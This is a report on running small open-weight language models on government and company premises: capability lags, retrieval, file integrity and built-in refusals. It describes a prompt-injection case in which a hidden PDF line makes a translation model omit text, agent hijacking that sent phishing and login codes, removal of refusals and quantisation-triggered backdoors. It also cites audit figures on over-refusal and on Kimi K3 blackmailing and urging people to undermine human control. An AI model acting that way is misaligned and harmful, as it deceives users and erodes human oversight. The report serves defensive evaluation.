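# Safety tooling for small open-weight models run on government and company premises

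## What an organisation takes on when it runs a model itself

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training. Software uses them to compute a reply to the text it receives. The file contains nearly all of the model's abilities, as well as its tendency to refuse some requests. Most users send their questions over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps the weights on its own machines and sends back an answer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it.

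An open-weight model comes with less than an open-source one. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training code and information about their training data, such as Apertus, and counts Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the formal open-source definition. The organisation that runs the model (the operator) can do without the recipe, because the weights alone are enough to run, inspect and change the model.

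In this report, a small model is one that runs on a single graphics card or server, which in practice means roughly 1 to 40 billion parameters. The limit is mostly memory, and operators can fit larger models by quantising them, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and takes up 132 gigabytes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a partner firm, OnPrem.ai, reduced it to about 53 gigabytes by storing some parameters with 8 bits and others with 4, so that it fits on one 96-gigabyte card.

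On-premise deployment means running the model on hardware that the using organisation controls. An air-gapped system has no outside network connection. Sovereign deployment concerns control more than location. It means that no foreign company or state can read the data, alter the model or switch it off, and it doesn't require open weights. The French state trialled a chat assistant for civil servants until June 2026, using proprietary models from the French company Mistral. Under an agreement that the Ministère de l'Économie (2025) published, these ran on dedicated servers with SecNumCloud status, a French security label for cloud services. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) puts the trial at 10,000 licences, and DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports more than half a million messages in the first six months.

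### Why governments and firms do it

Confidentiality is the reason that comes up most often for running a model locally. Employees of the canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, may use the online translator DeepL, but they have to follow data protection rules and, where necessary, anonymise documents by hand, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. With a translator in the canton's own data centre, they no longer have to do this anonymising. *Sovereign AI for public services*, by Bayes Impact, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for public bodies, describes government partners who cannot send citizens' data to an outside service under any conditions. Staff may also use AI tools on their own when their employer offers none. Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), inspectors for the French government, estimate that unregulated use of AI could involve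 up to 40% of public employees. For many offices, the realistic alternative to a local model is therefore that staff paste case files into consumer chatbots.

Another reason is continuity, since a hosted provider can raise its price or retire a model that an office has built its work around, whereas the office can keep using a model it has downloaded. Language is also a reason, at least for countries whose languages the big companies neglect. Xu and colleagues had bilingual annotators rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. Apertus 1.5 with 8 billion parameters scored 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, scored 3.5, and Mistral's small Ministral model scored zero.

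Saving money is the least reliable reason for an organisation to run a model itself. It pays no fee per question, but it must pay for graphics cards and for people who can run them. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%, while 17% complained of poor performance. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling. Paul Henninger, a KPMG consultant interviewed in *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026), said of AI in general that firms underestimate what they will have to spend on the data, security, governance and skills around it.

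### What stays behind at the provider

A company that hosts a model also provides software and staff to support it, and a customer may not notice most of this until it is gone. Safety tooling is a large part of what is missing when an organisation runs a model itself.

| What a hosted provider does | What happens once an operator downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters: separate classifiers screen requests on the way in and answers on the way out | They stay with the provider. The operator has to install its own. |
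| Misuse monitoring: staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many accounts | The developer sees no traffic. The operator sees only its own. |
| Account suspension | The developer has no account to close. The operator can still bar its own staff. |
| Silent updates: the provider swaps in a corrected model or filter behind the same address | The operator must fetch, test and install each new version. |
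| Incident response: a team investigates a fault and withdraws the faulty version | Nobody can recall the copies. The operator needs a team of its own. |
| Fallback models: a request that one model fails or refuses goes to another | They vanish unless the operator hosts a second model. |

The only safeguard that comes with the model file is the model's own training to refuse. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* observes that the leading companies increasingly compete on the stack around the weights, including safety tooling, and that open-weight models come with none of it by default. The Centre is a think tank that argues for more public spending on this stack, which may affect its emphasis, but the claim is easy to check against a real release. The model card of Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* states that the model comes without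 an output filter. It also advises operators to download new weights every six months, partly because the developers use new weights to carry out people's requests to have their personal data removed. On an air-gapped site, someone has to bring in each new file by hand and test it.

The table mixes two kinds of backstop, by which I mean whatever catches a local model's failures from outside.

  

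Safeguards (filters, monitoring and suspensions) are meant to stop a model from doing what it should not do, but they don't make up for a weaker model's lack of ability. For example, a filter will block a request for a nerve agent recipe but let through a discharge letter with the wrong dose, an error that a stronger model might detect, because nothing about the letter looks harmful.

The safeguard layer is easier to replace than the fallback to a stronger model, because classifiers that screen text can be small enough for an operator to run beside the main model on its own hardware. An air-gapped organisation that already runs the best model its hardware can hold has no stronger model to call, so its hard cases have to go to a person or go unanswered. Published comparisons tend not to show this loss. Mozilla notes that two of the leading closed models appear in its rankings as deployed systems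 with fallbacks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of an open model run alone. Some of the gap between small open models and these closed ones comes from the systems around the models.

### Three deployments in late 2026

Ticino's translator is the best documented of the small ones. It uses Apertus, a model developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and first released in September 2025. The local company Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version for translation (trained it further on its own examples). On Artificialy's own benchmark, this raised the score from 90% to 94%, above the 92% of the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. The tool runs on graphics processors in the canton's data centre, and EPFL describes a first test with around 100 employees. By July 2026, CSCS (2026) was describing the service as in use. Two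 months later, Swissinfo wrote that the canton's migration office benefits most and that the canton had decided to switch to Apertus, so the move from the previous model may still have been under way.

The published safety work concerns the base model. Xu and colleagues included about 16,000 examples of refusals and similar behaviour among 3.7 million training conversations, left most of the safety training to later stages, and ran standard safety tests. They also reviewed every release candidate by hand on subjects such as weapons and child sexual abuse, and could block its release. For that review they made copies with the refusals removed, reasoning that anyone who downloaded the model could do the same. This is more than many developers publish, but it included no tests of Artificialy's fine-tuned translator. The canton's own contribution is Cantone Ticino's *Direttive sull'Intelligenza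 Artificiale (IA)* (2026), which sets rules for staff and points them to training courses.

In France, the state's digital directorate, DINUM, runs a shared service called Albert API. It gives public administrations access to a range of models through one interface, so that each ministry need not operate its own AI infrastructure. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) dates the service to 2024, and any state civil servant can apply for access. DINUM's *Modèles disponibles* lists models from Ministral 3, with 8.9 billion parameters, for simple tasks such as classification, to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b for complex ones. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was on trial until 1 December 2026 as a candidate for the mid-range model.

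The safety measures that DINUM and the OECD describe are mostly administrative: trial periods, request limits and usage tracking. DINUM was more specific about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it put on trial until 31 October with a warning that its answers might show some forms of censorship and a recommendation to use it only for writing code. A ministry that uses Albert API is in effect a customer of a hosted provider again, except that the provider is the state. This helps with safety because DINUM can install a filter once for everybody, and an application can switch to a larger model if the small one is inadequate.

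Hospitals are the third case and the least documented. Bayes Impact names the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) and the employment agency France Travail among the users of its platform. Its engineers run a Gemma 4 model and Mistral Small 3.1, both under 30 billion parameters, on dedicated servers, but Bayes Impact does not say which model or hardware the hospitals use. As a safeguard, the platform bases each answer on passages retrieved from documents the institution has validated, and cites them. In Ticino, the director of the research institute IDSIA said in USI's *Apertus* that his team was building a system to write discharge records for the cantonal hospitals, on servers in Lugano with no data going abroad. Both accounts come from the organisations supplying or building the systems, and neither includes error rates.

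### Five ways it can fail

The tools an operator can install work against different failures, including unintentional errors by the model, harmful requests, prompt injection, modifications that weaken the model's safety, and misuse by the operator itself. A tool that helps with one of these may do nothing for another.

The everyday failure is a wrong answer to a harmless question, with no attack involved. On a test of short factual questions, Xu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 answered 71.5% falsely and 15.2% correctly, and declined the rest. Looking things up in documents helps, but it introduces other errors. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool for citizens and got an inaccurate figure for the city's population, partly because the retrieval software had not picked the most recent source. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus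 in client projects.

A harmful request comes from the user, who asks for something the model ought to refuse. When Xu and colleagues put such requests to the same model, it complied with 1.3% of those asked plainly and 31.5% of those that used jailbreaks, which are prompts people had written to get round refusals. They say that the main defence against malicious misuse is the models' limited ability. This offers some reassurance about weapons but less about threatening letters, which a small model can write well enough.

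Prompt injection can happen even when the user means no harm. A model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose an applicant sends the migration office a PDF with a line in white type that instructs the translation model to leave out the paragraph on a criminal conviction. The clerk asks for an ordinary translation and gets one without that paragraph. An air gap limits where stolen data can go, but it doesn't keep out an instruction that arrives inside a document. The more the model can reach, the more damage such an instruction can do. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, guidance from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns of threats to the confidentiality of data and the integrity of connected systems.

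Modifying a model can remove its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of models with their refusals deliberately removed circulate on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so an operator could install one without realising it. It also cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations failed to detect the loss. A project like Ticino's should worry about this second risk, because its main purpose was fine-tuning. Quantisation also modifies a model. OnPrem.ai found that 8-bit storage left Apertus almost unchanged, but 4-bit storage in one part of the smaller version made it produce invalid numbers instead of text. That fault is obvious, whereas a loss of refusals is much harder to notice in a model that still translates well.

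Misuse by the operator differs from the other risks because the operator controls the safeguards. An employer can detect and stop an employee's misuse, but if the institution itself decides to profile its critics, for example, it also controls all the on-site filters and logs. A hosted provider could notice such use and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model has only a licence and perhaps a usage policy. The Centre for Future Generations cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which their licence prohibited, as a sign of how little these achieve once the weights are released. Tools that the operator can switch off do not solve this problem, which requires outsiders with a right to inspect how the model is used.

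### What the operator gets in return

An operator that runs the weights itself also gains things that a provider's customers normally lack. The most unusual is access to the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each word. A small classifier called a probe can check them for signs of problems while the model is still writing. Xu and colleagues describe a probe for hallucinations in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus that scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe failed at first because the model's activations grow about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers, and it worked only after technical corrections. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Daftari that a firm can run a model entirely on its own servers and still understand very little of what it might do.

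A clearer benefit is that the organisation can keep the model version fixed. If nobody changes the weights or the software around them, last month's test results still describe the system running today, and an auditor can reproduce a disputed answer far more easily. However, whoever controls the model file decides whether it stays fixed. On Albert API, an application that requests "mistral-medium-2508" now gets Mistral Medium 3.5, so a ministry's model can be silently updated even within a sovereign service.

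The operator can also log every request, every document the model read, every answer and the result of every check. A hosted provider's customer sees only what it sends and receives. These logs help the operator find out what went wrong, but in a hospital they also create a second copy of patients' records, which the hospital has to protect.

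## How far small open models lag, and which gaps matter for safety

People usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's score on an index, find the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high, and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method for 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

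Counted this way, a model's lag grows by a day every day. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and further behind in December, though the model was no worse. An operator that keeps its model version fixed therefore falls further behind until it installs a new model. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the count measures only the lag behind models on sale.

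Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages over several models instead. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and 7 points.

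The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a somewhat shorter cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models. That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

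The cyber figure matters to operators mainly because attackers can use the large models too. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Attackers have more time to exploit a site that carries its patches in by hand, and the model on the site's own server will be much weaker than theirs.

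A model that runs on a single graphics card will be weaker than the leading open models, because none of them fits on one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of open models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require fifteen 96-gigabyte cards. In September Mozilla put the best model for a single server 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' general index, and the best for a single card 23 points below. Headlines that put open models three or four months behind therefore don't apply to what a hospital with one card can run.

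### Models that do fit

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch also noted that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The card and models are now older, but the estimate has held up fairly well.

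Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares two small models from spring 2026 with GPT-5 on the firm's general index. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, with 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its low setting. Both small models run unquantised on one 80-gigabyte card. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost eight months before Gemma 4 came out. The lag is longer if an earlier closed model had already scored as high.

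The lag appears longer for another model of this size on Epoch AI's index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144. Epoch dates the first closed model above 144 to 31 March 2025, eleven months earlier. This lag is uncertain because Epoch's range for the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that range alone equals more than eight months of progress.

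The most recent scores, from late November 2026 or later, are in Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*, a ranking of open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini share first place with 300 points on the index that Raschka used. Closed models had already reached 323 points, Ergo's score, 177 days before 3 December, so the best small models are at least 177 days behind. A fair guess is that a good small model is six months to a year behind closed models when it is released.

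Few public bodies run a small model on the day it appears, though. Gemma 4 31B, which DINUM had on trial, scores 253 in the same ranking. It was level with GPT-5's low setting in April, so an office using it in December 2026 has roughly what closed models offered sixteen months before, if not earlier. For most operators, the delay from trials and procurement may matter more than which small model is currently ahead.

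### Why the figures move

The measured gap between small and large models depends heavily on the tests used, as the scores of Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, show. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) put it one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. That result would have removed much of the difference Mozilla reported between models that run on one card and models that run on one server, so Mozilla's figures probably predate it. Artificial Analysis then moved to a new version of its index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, GLM-5.3 scores 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.

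Newer competitors explain some of this, and harder tests explain much of the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model scores 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but 5.6% on version 4.0. Once most models pass most of a test, it no longer separates them, and a small model can look as capable as a large one until someone writes harder questions. Small differences in score mean little in any case. Artificial Analysis' ranking, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, gave Nanbeige4.3-33B 306 points in an earlier edition and 299 in the later one.

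The published scores also come from runs in which the model had plenty of time. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the user can set how much it writes. Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 at its highest reasoning setting, taking 27.9 minutes per task on Alibaba's servers, and 10 with reasoning switched off, taking 15 minutes. An office that shares one card among a hundred employees will be tempted to switch reasoning off, which would halve the published score. Quantisation may lower the score further.

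### What a smaller model forgets

Small models lag most in factual knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 overall and beat it 55 to 46 on tasks that involve using tools. But on Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts points for wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model of the same generation as Qwen3.5 27B scored −30.

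Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* isolates the effect better because it compares the model with others that have nearly the same score on Epoch's overall index. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the 35-billion-parameter model got 20% right, Gemma 4 31B got 10%, and a 235-billion-parameter Alibaba model from July 2025 got 40%. The best model of any kind got 94%. The three open models were much closer on graduate-level science questions, scoring 82%, 76% and 80% respectively.

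Newer small models still have this problem. Qwen3.8 27B, which came so close to far larger models in August, answers 17.3% of the Omniscience questions correctly, while The Decoder puts the much larger Qwen3.8 Max at around 31%. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy on this test is strongly related to size among open models generally. Other abilities decline much more slowly as models get smaller. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports scores of 65%, 69% and 75% for the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

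A likely reason is that training texts repeat methods more often than they repeat most facts. The steps of a percentage calculation appear in many texts, and a model can store them once and reuse them. The filing deadline for a minor housing benefit may appear in only a handful, and storing it helps with nothing else. A model with fewer parameters can store less, and rare facts are the first to be lost. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models cannot close this knowledge gap with reasoning effort alone.

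An average lag can mislead. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and a small model scores 3 points above last year's closed model on nine of them and 27 points below it on the tenth, which covers rare facts. The averages are equal, so the small model is "one year behind", but on rare facts it could be several years behind, and the average would not show it. Offices like Ticino's work with rare facts, since cantonal rules and local fee schedules make up very little of the text any model is trained on.

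The resulting errors are also hard to spot. Readers notice ungrammatical German in the first line, but a model that writes excellent German and hasn't retained the income threshold for a benefit will often give a plausible number instead. Small models have improved fastest at the things users notice, so clerks may trust the facts more than they should.

### What local documents can make up for

Retrieval is the usual remedy. Software searches the operator's own documents for passages that match the question and gives them to the model, which can then read the threshold instead of having to remember it. Small models recall such facts badly but can read them from a passage rather well, provided the text is simple enough. The results for Qwen3.8 27B, again from Artificial Analysis, show how much the simplicity of the text matters.

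| Task | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts without documents | 17.3% |
| Bringing together information from long texts | 82.0% |
| Reasoning over long medical documents | 22.8% |
| Reasoning over professional documents, all parts correct | 16.4% |
| Using tools to handle banking requests | 48.0% |
| Carrying out workflows in office software | 48.2% |

The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. Even so, 82% on ordinary long texts and 22.8% on medical ones is a warning for a hospital that plans to use a model to summarize patient files. The professional-document test gives no credit for a mostly correct answer, which is strict but reasonable for details such as drug doses, where a small error can matter.

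Small open models are also limited in how much text they can take in at once. The limit is about 384 pages for Qwen3.8 27B and half that for some models of its size. A thick case file won't fit, so the retrieval software has to choose which pages to give the model. Large open models also have trouble with long texts. In Mozilla's comparison of how well models retrieve several scattered facts from a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a far larger model than any in the table, found 41%.

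Retrieval helps least when nobody knows there is something to look up. If a clerk asks for a threshold, the software searches for it. But if a doctor asks for a discharge letter, and two of the drugs in the file interact dangerously in patients with a rare condition, the search may never fetch the page on interactions because the request doesn't mention them. A model with broad knowledge might point out the problem unprompted. An operator can add a drug database and a rule that checks every letter against it, but this only catches dangers that somebody anticipated.

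So retrieval can close the gap on facts that the institution has written down, keeps current and can find with an ordinary search. Liip's wrong population figure, mentioned earlier, came from an outdated page, and a larger model given the same page might well have repeated it. Small models still lag in the background knowledge that a professional applies without being asked, and in reasoning over difficult documents once the software has found them.

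Tool use, in which the model operates other software, is harder to judge. For instance, the model might look up an account and change its address. Small models have made some of their largest gains here, as Qwen3.5 27B's lead over GPT-5 indicates. But with a success rate of 48% on banking requests, more than half are still wrong or unfinished. These errors are riskier than wrong answers in a chat window because a wrong entry in a register takes effect at once, before anyone has read it. On these figures, a small model might draft such changes for a person to approve, but it should not make them alone.

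### National languages

The published lags are of little use for most European languages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a multilingual index covering sixteen languages, which the firm reports separately and leaves out of its general index. It includes only six of the EU's 24 official languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), so it has no figures for Polish or Greek, for example. The test also consists of exam-style questions, and a model can answer those correctly in a language but still write poor official letters in it.

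A model's size predicts its factual knowledge better than its ability in a particular language. The small Apertus model, whose training data included Romansh, translated into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, far better than a European model nearly three times its size. A general index would probably rank the two models quite differently, so an office in Graubünden that relied on the index could choose a model that is useless to it. The risk is smaller for a widely spoken language such as French, though a small model may still know less about French institutions than about American ones.

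Retrieval can help a model use official terms consistently by supplying a glossary, but it can't teach the grammar of a language the model handles poorly. Fine-tuning can help with grammar, as can choosing a model whose developers prioritized the language.

### Do public tasks need a frontier model?

Many people who build these systems would say this lag doesn't matter, and they have a good case. Most office work is sorting messages, translating letters, summarising meetings and finding the right paragraph in a regulation. DINUM directs users with simple tasks to its smallest model, and Ticino's fine-tuned translator outscored a much larger untuned one. Closed models from sixteen months ago were already good enough for millions of people to use at work. If those models could do a task, later progress in mathematics or hacking by frontier models doesn't make the local model any worse at it.

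Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ticino's result comes from the company that built the translator. Mozilla concludes that either an open or a closed model will do for jobs that take a person under eight hours, which would cover nearly all office work. It relies on data from the evaluator METR on the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and no benefits office could accept a 50% failure rate. Mozilla's comparison also concerns the best open models, which are too large to run on one graphics card.

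The argument also assumes that all cases of a task are equally hard. Suppose an office translates 200 letters a day, and a small model makes a serious mistake in 2% of them while a frontier model does so in 1%. Anyone who tried both for an afternoon would call them equally good. But the small model produces two more bad letters a day, or about 500 in a working year, and these are likely to cluster in unusual cases, such as letters involving an uncommon legal status, a rare illness or a dialect. Mistakes are hardest to put right for the people in these cases, and a hosted service could have passed some of their letters to a stronger model.

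Whether those 500 letters do harm depends on who would notice the mistakes. If a model sends an email to the wrong department, the department sends it back. People who attended a meeting can catch errors in its summary. A translation is riskier because the person who most needs it is often least able to check it. An answer about eligibility is riskier still, since a citizen who is wrongly told he doesn't qualify may never apply.

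## How safe the weights are before any tools are added

Unlike its knowledge, a small model's refusals depend less on its size than on how the developer trained it and how others have since modified the model file.

### Checking that the file is the right one

A checksum is a short string of characters computed from a file. If a single bit of a 50-gigabyte model changes, the checksum changes completely. An operator can detect a damaged or swapped download by comparing the checksum of the downloaded file with the one the developer published. This helps little if the file and the published checksum come from the same web page, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the checksum.

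A digital signature is harder to fake. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which the operator should get separately from the file. An air-gapped site should check the signature again after staff carry the file in, since someone could also swap it on the way.

Some model file formats can carry an attack on the server. Older model files often use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands that run as soon as software opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so opening it doesn't run any code. Some models also need Python scripts supplied by their developer, and someone should read these before running them.

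These checks confirm that the operator has the file the developer released and that it is safe to open. They don't show how the model will behave, because a tendency learned in training is spread across billions of numbers that all look ordinary.

Political censorship can be built into a model's weights. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Every genuine copy behaves this way, so an office that tested its copy only in English would have noticed little of the censorship.

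An attacker can also build a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised, according to research cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). An operator could verify such a model, test it thoroughly, then compress it to fit the server and end up running the harmful version.

Third parties make many of the compressed copies that people download, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. It is safer to download the original, verify it and compress it in-house. The operator should then record a checksum for each new file to prove that the model it tested in March is the one running in June.

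### How well the built-in refusals hold

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so the results show what its models do without the company's filters. CAISI found that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

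CAISI also tested the models as agents, which operate software such as email. It measured how often they followed instructions planted by prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model followed these instructions 12 times as often, on average, as those based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong reports that an older DeepSeek model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

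Openness alone cannot explain these differences, because anyone can download gpt-oss too. If the 8% is a simple average over the four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and reached 32% only if the other three refused every one. Ticong's range of 5 to 12% for American models suggests that its actual rate was much lower. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how the developers trained their models. gpt-oss is also the fairest comparison for an operator, since filters at OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved the closed models' results.

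The US Commerce Secretary used the evaluation politically, presenting it as proof that "American AI dominates". A gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but a tester with less at stake would need to confirm smaller differences.

A year later, another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran an 8-bit version on its own servers without added filters, much as a self-hosting operator would. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it complied with few of them either way. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones, which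 had their filters on.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was worded. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software used in the Chrome browser, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. An employee who doesn't state a malicious purpose may therefore get help that the model would refuse if they stated it. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

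*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a similar weakness in a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or carry them out in a simulation. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

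On the Chrome tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average of the leading American models at 76.2%. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so these scores compare skill, not safety in deployment. Small differences between scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report on it.

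GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are far too large for one graphics card, but Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, fits easily. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested it with no added tools. The model blocked 69.0% of 200 harmful prompts and allowed 98.5% of 200 harmless ones. On a different set of 400 harmful prompts, it gave unsafe answers to 15.75%. The small Apertus model failed on jailbreaks about as often as Qwen3-4B failed on harmful prompts in the first test. The prompts and scoring differ too much to rank the two models, but an operator can expect a small model on its own to fail on roughly a sixth to a third of the harmful requests in a demanding test.

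All of these rates describe what people can achieve by typing prompts. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. In an office, an administrator with access to the model file can do this, unlike a clerk who sees only a chat window.

### What happened to Kimi K3 without its filter

A customer of a hosted service usually can't tell whether the model or the provider's filter blocked a request. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, Anzen Research, 2026) tried to separate the two by testing Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and then testing the official weights at another hosting company that used no filter. Reasoning mode was on at Moonshot and off at the other company.

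| Test | Moonshot's service (filter on, reasoning on) | Official weights elsewhere (no filter, reasoning off) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score when tempted to lie (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Moonshot's filter probably explains most of the difference in refusals, because its service returned blank replies to most of the harmless prompts, whereas a model normally declines in words. By these figures, the unfiltered weights let through 13.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 2% at Moonshot, but Moonshot's service also refused 70% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set designed to catch models that refuse too much, so the rate for ordinary office questions would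 be lower. An operator who downloads Kimi K3 loses this filter but can replace it with a guard model (a separate model that screens requests and answers) tuned to the operator's own work.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the filter and the reasoning mode changed together. A filter can block an answer but can't make it more truthful, so the reasoning mode is the more likely cause of the difference in honesty, unless the scoring counted blank replies as honest. Either could explain the differences in blackmail and persuasion. Separating their effects would take two more runs, one with only the filter on and one with only reasoning on. An operator can test the effect of reasoning on its own server, and should do so before switching reasoning off to save time.

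The audit has other weaknesses. Agarwal was its only author, Moonshot had not yet replied to his findings, and an appendix lists refusal rates that are hard to reconcile with the ones above. He concludes that no single score describes the model, because the results change several-fold with the setup, and this conclusion is well supported. A safety score measured on a developer's hosted service is not good evidence that the weights are safe to run on their own.

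### How compression affects refusals

Quantising a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. This usually leaves the model nearly as capable, but it may affect refusals more. Kaya cites earlier findings that refusal is concentrated in the first few words of a reply and depends on a single direction in the model's activations. When a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, a small change in the weights can alter its opening words, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from them.

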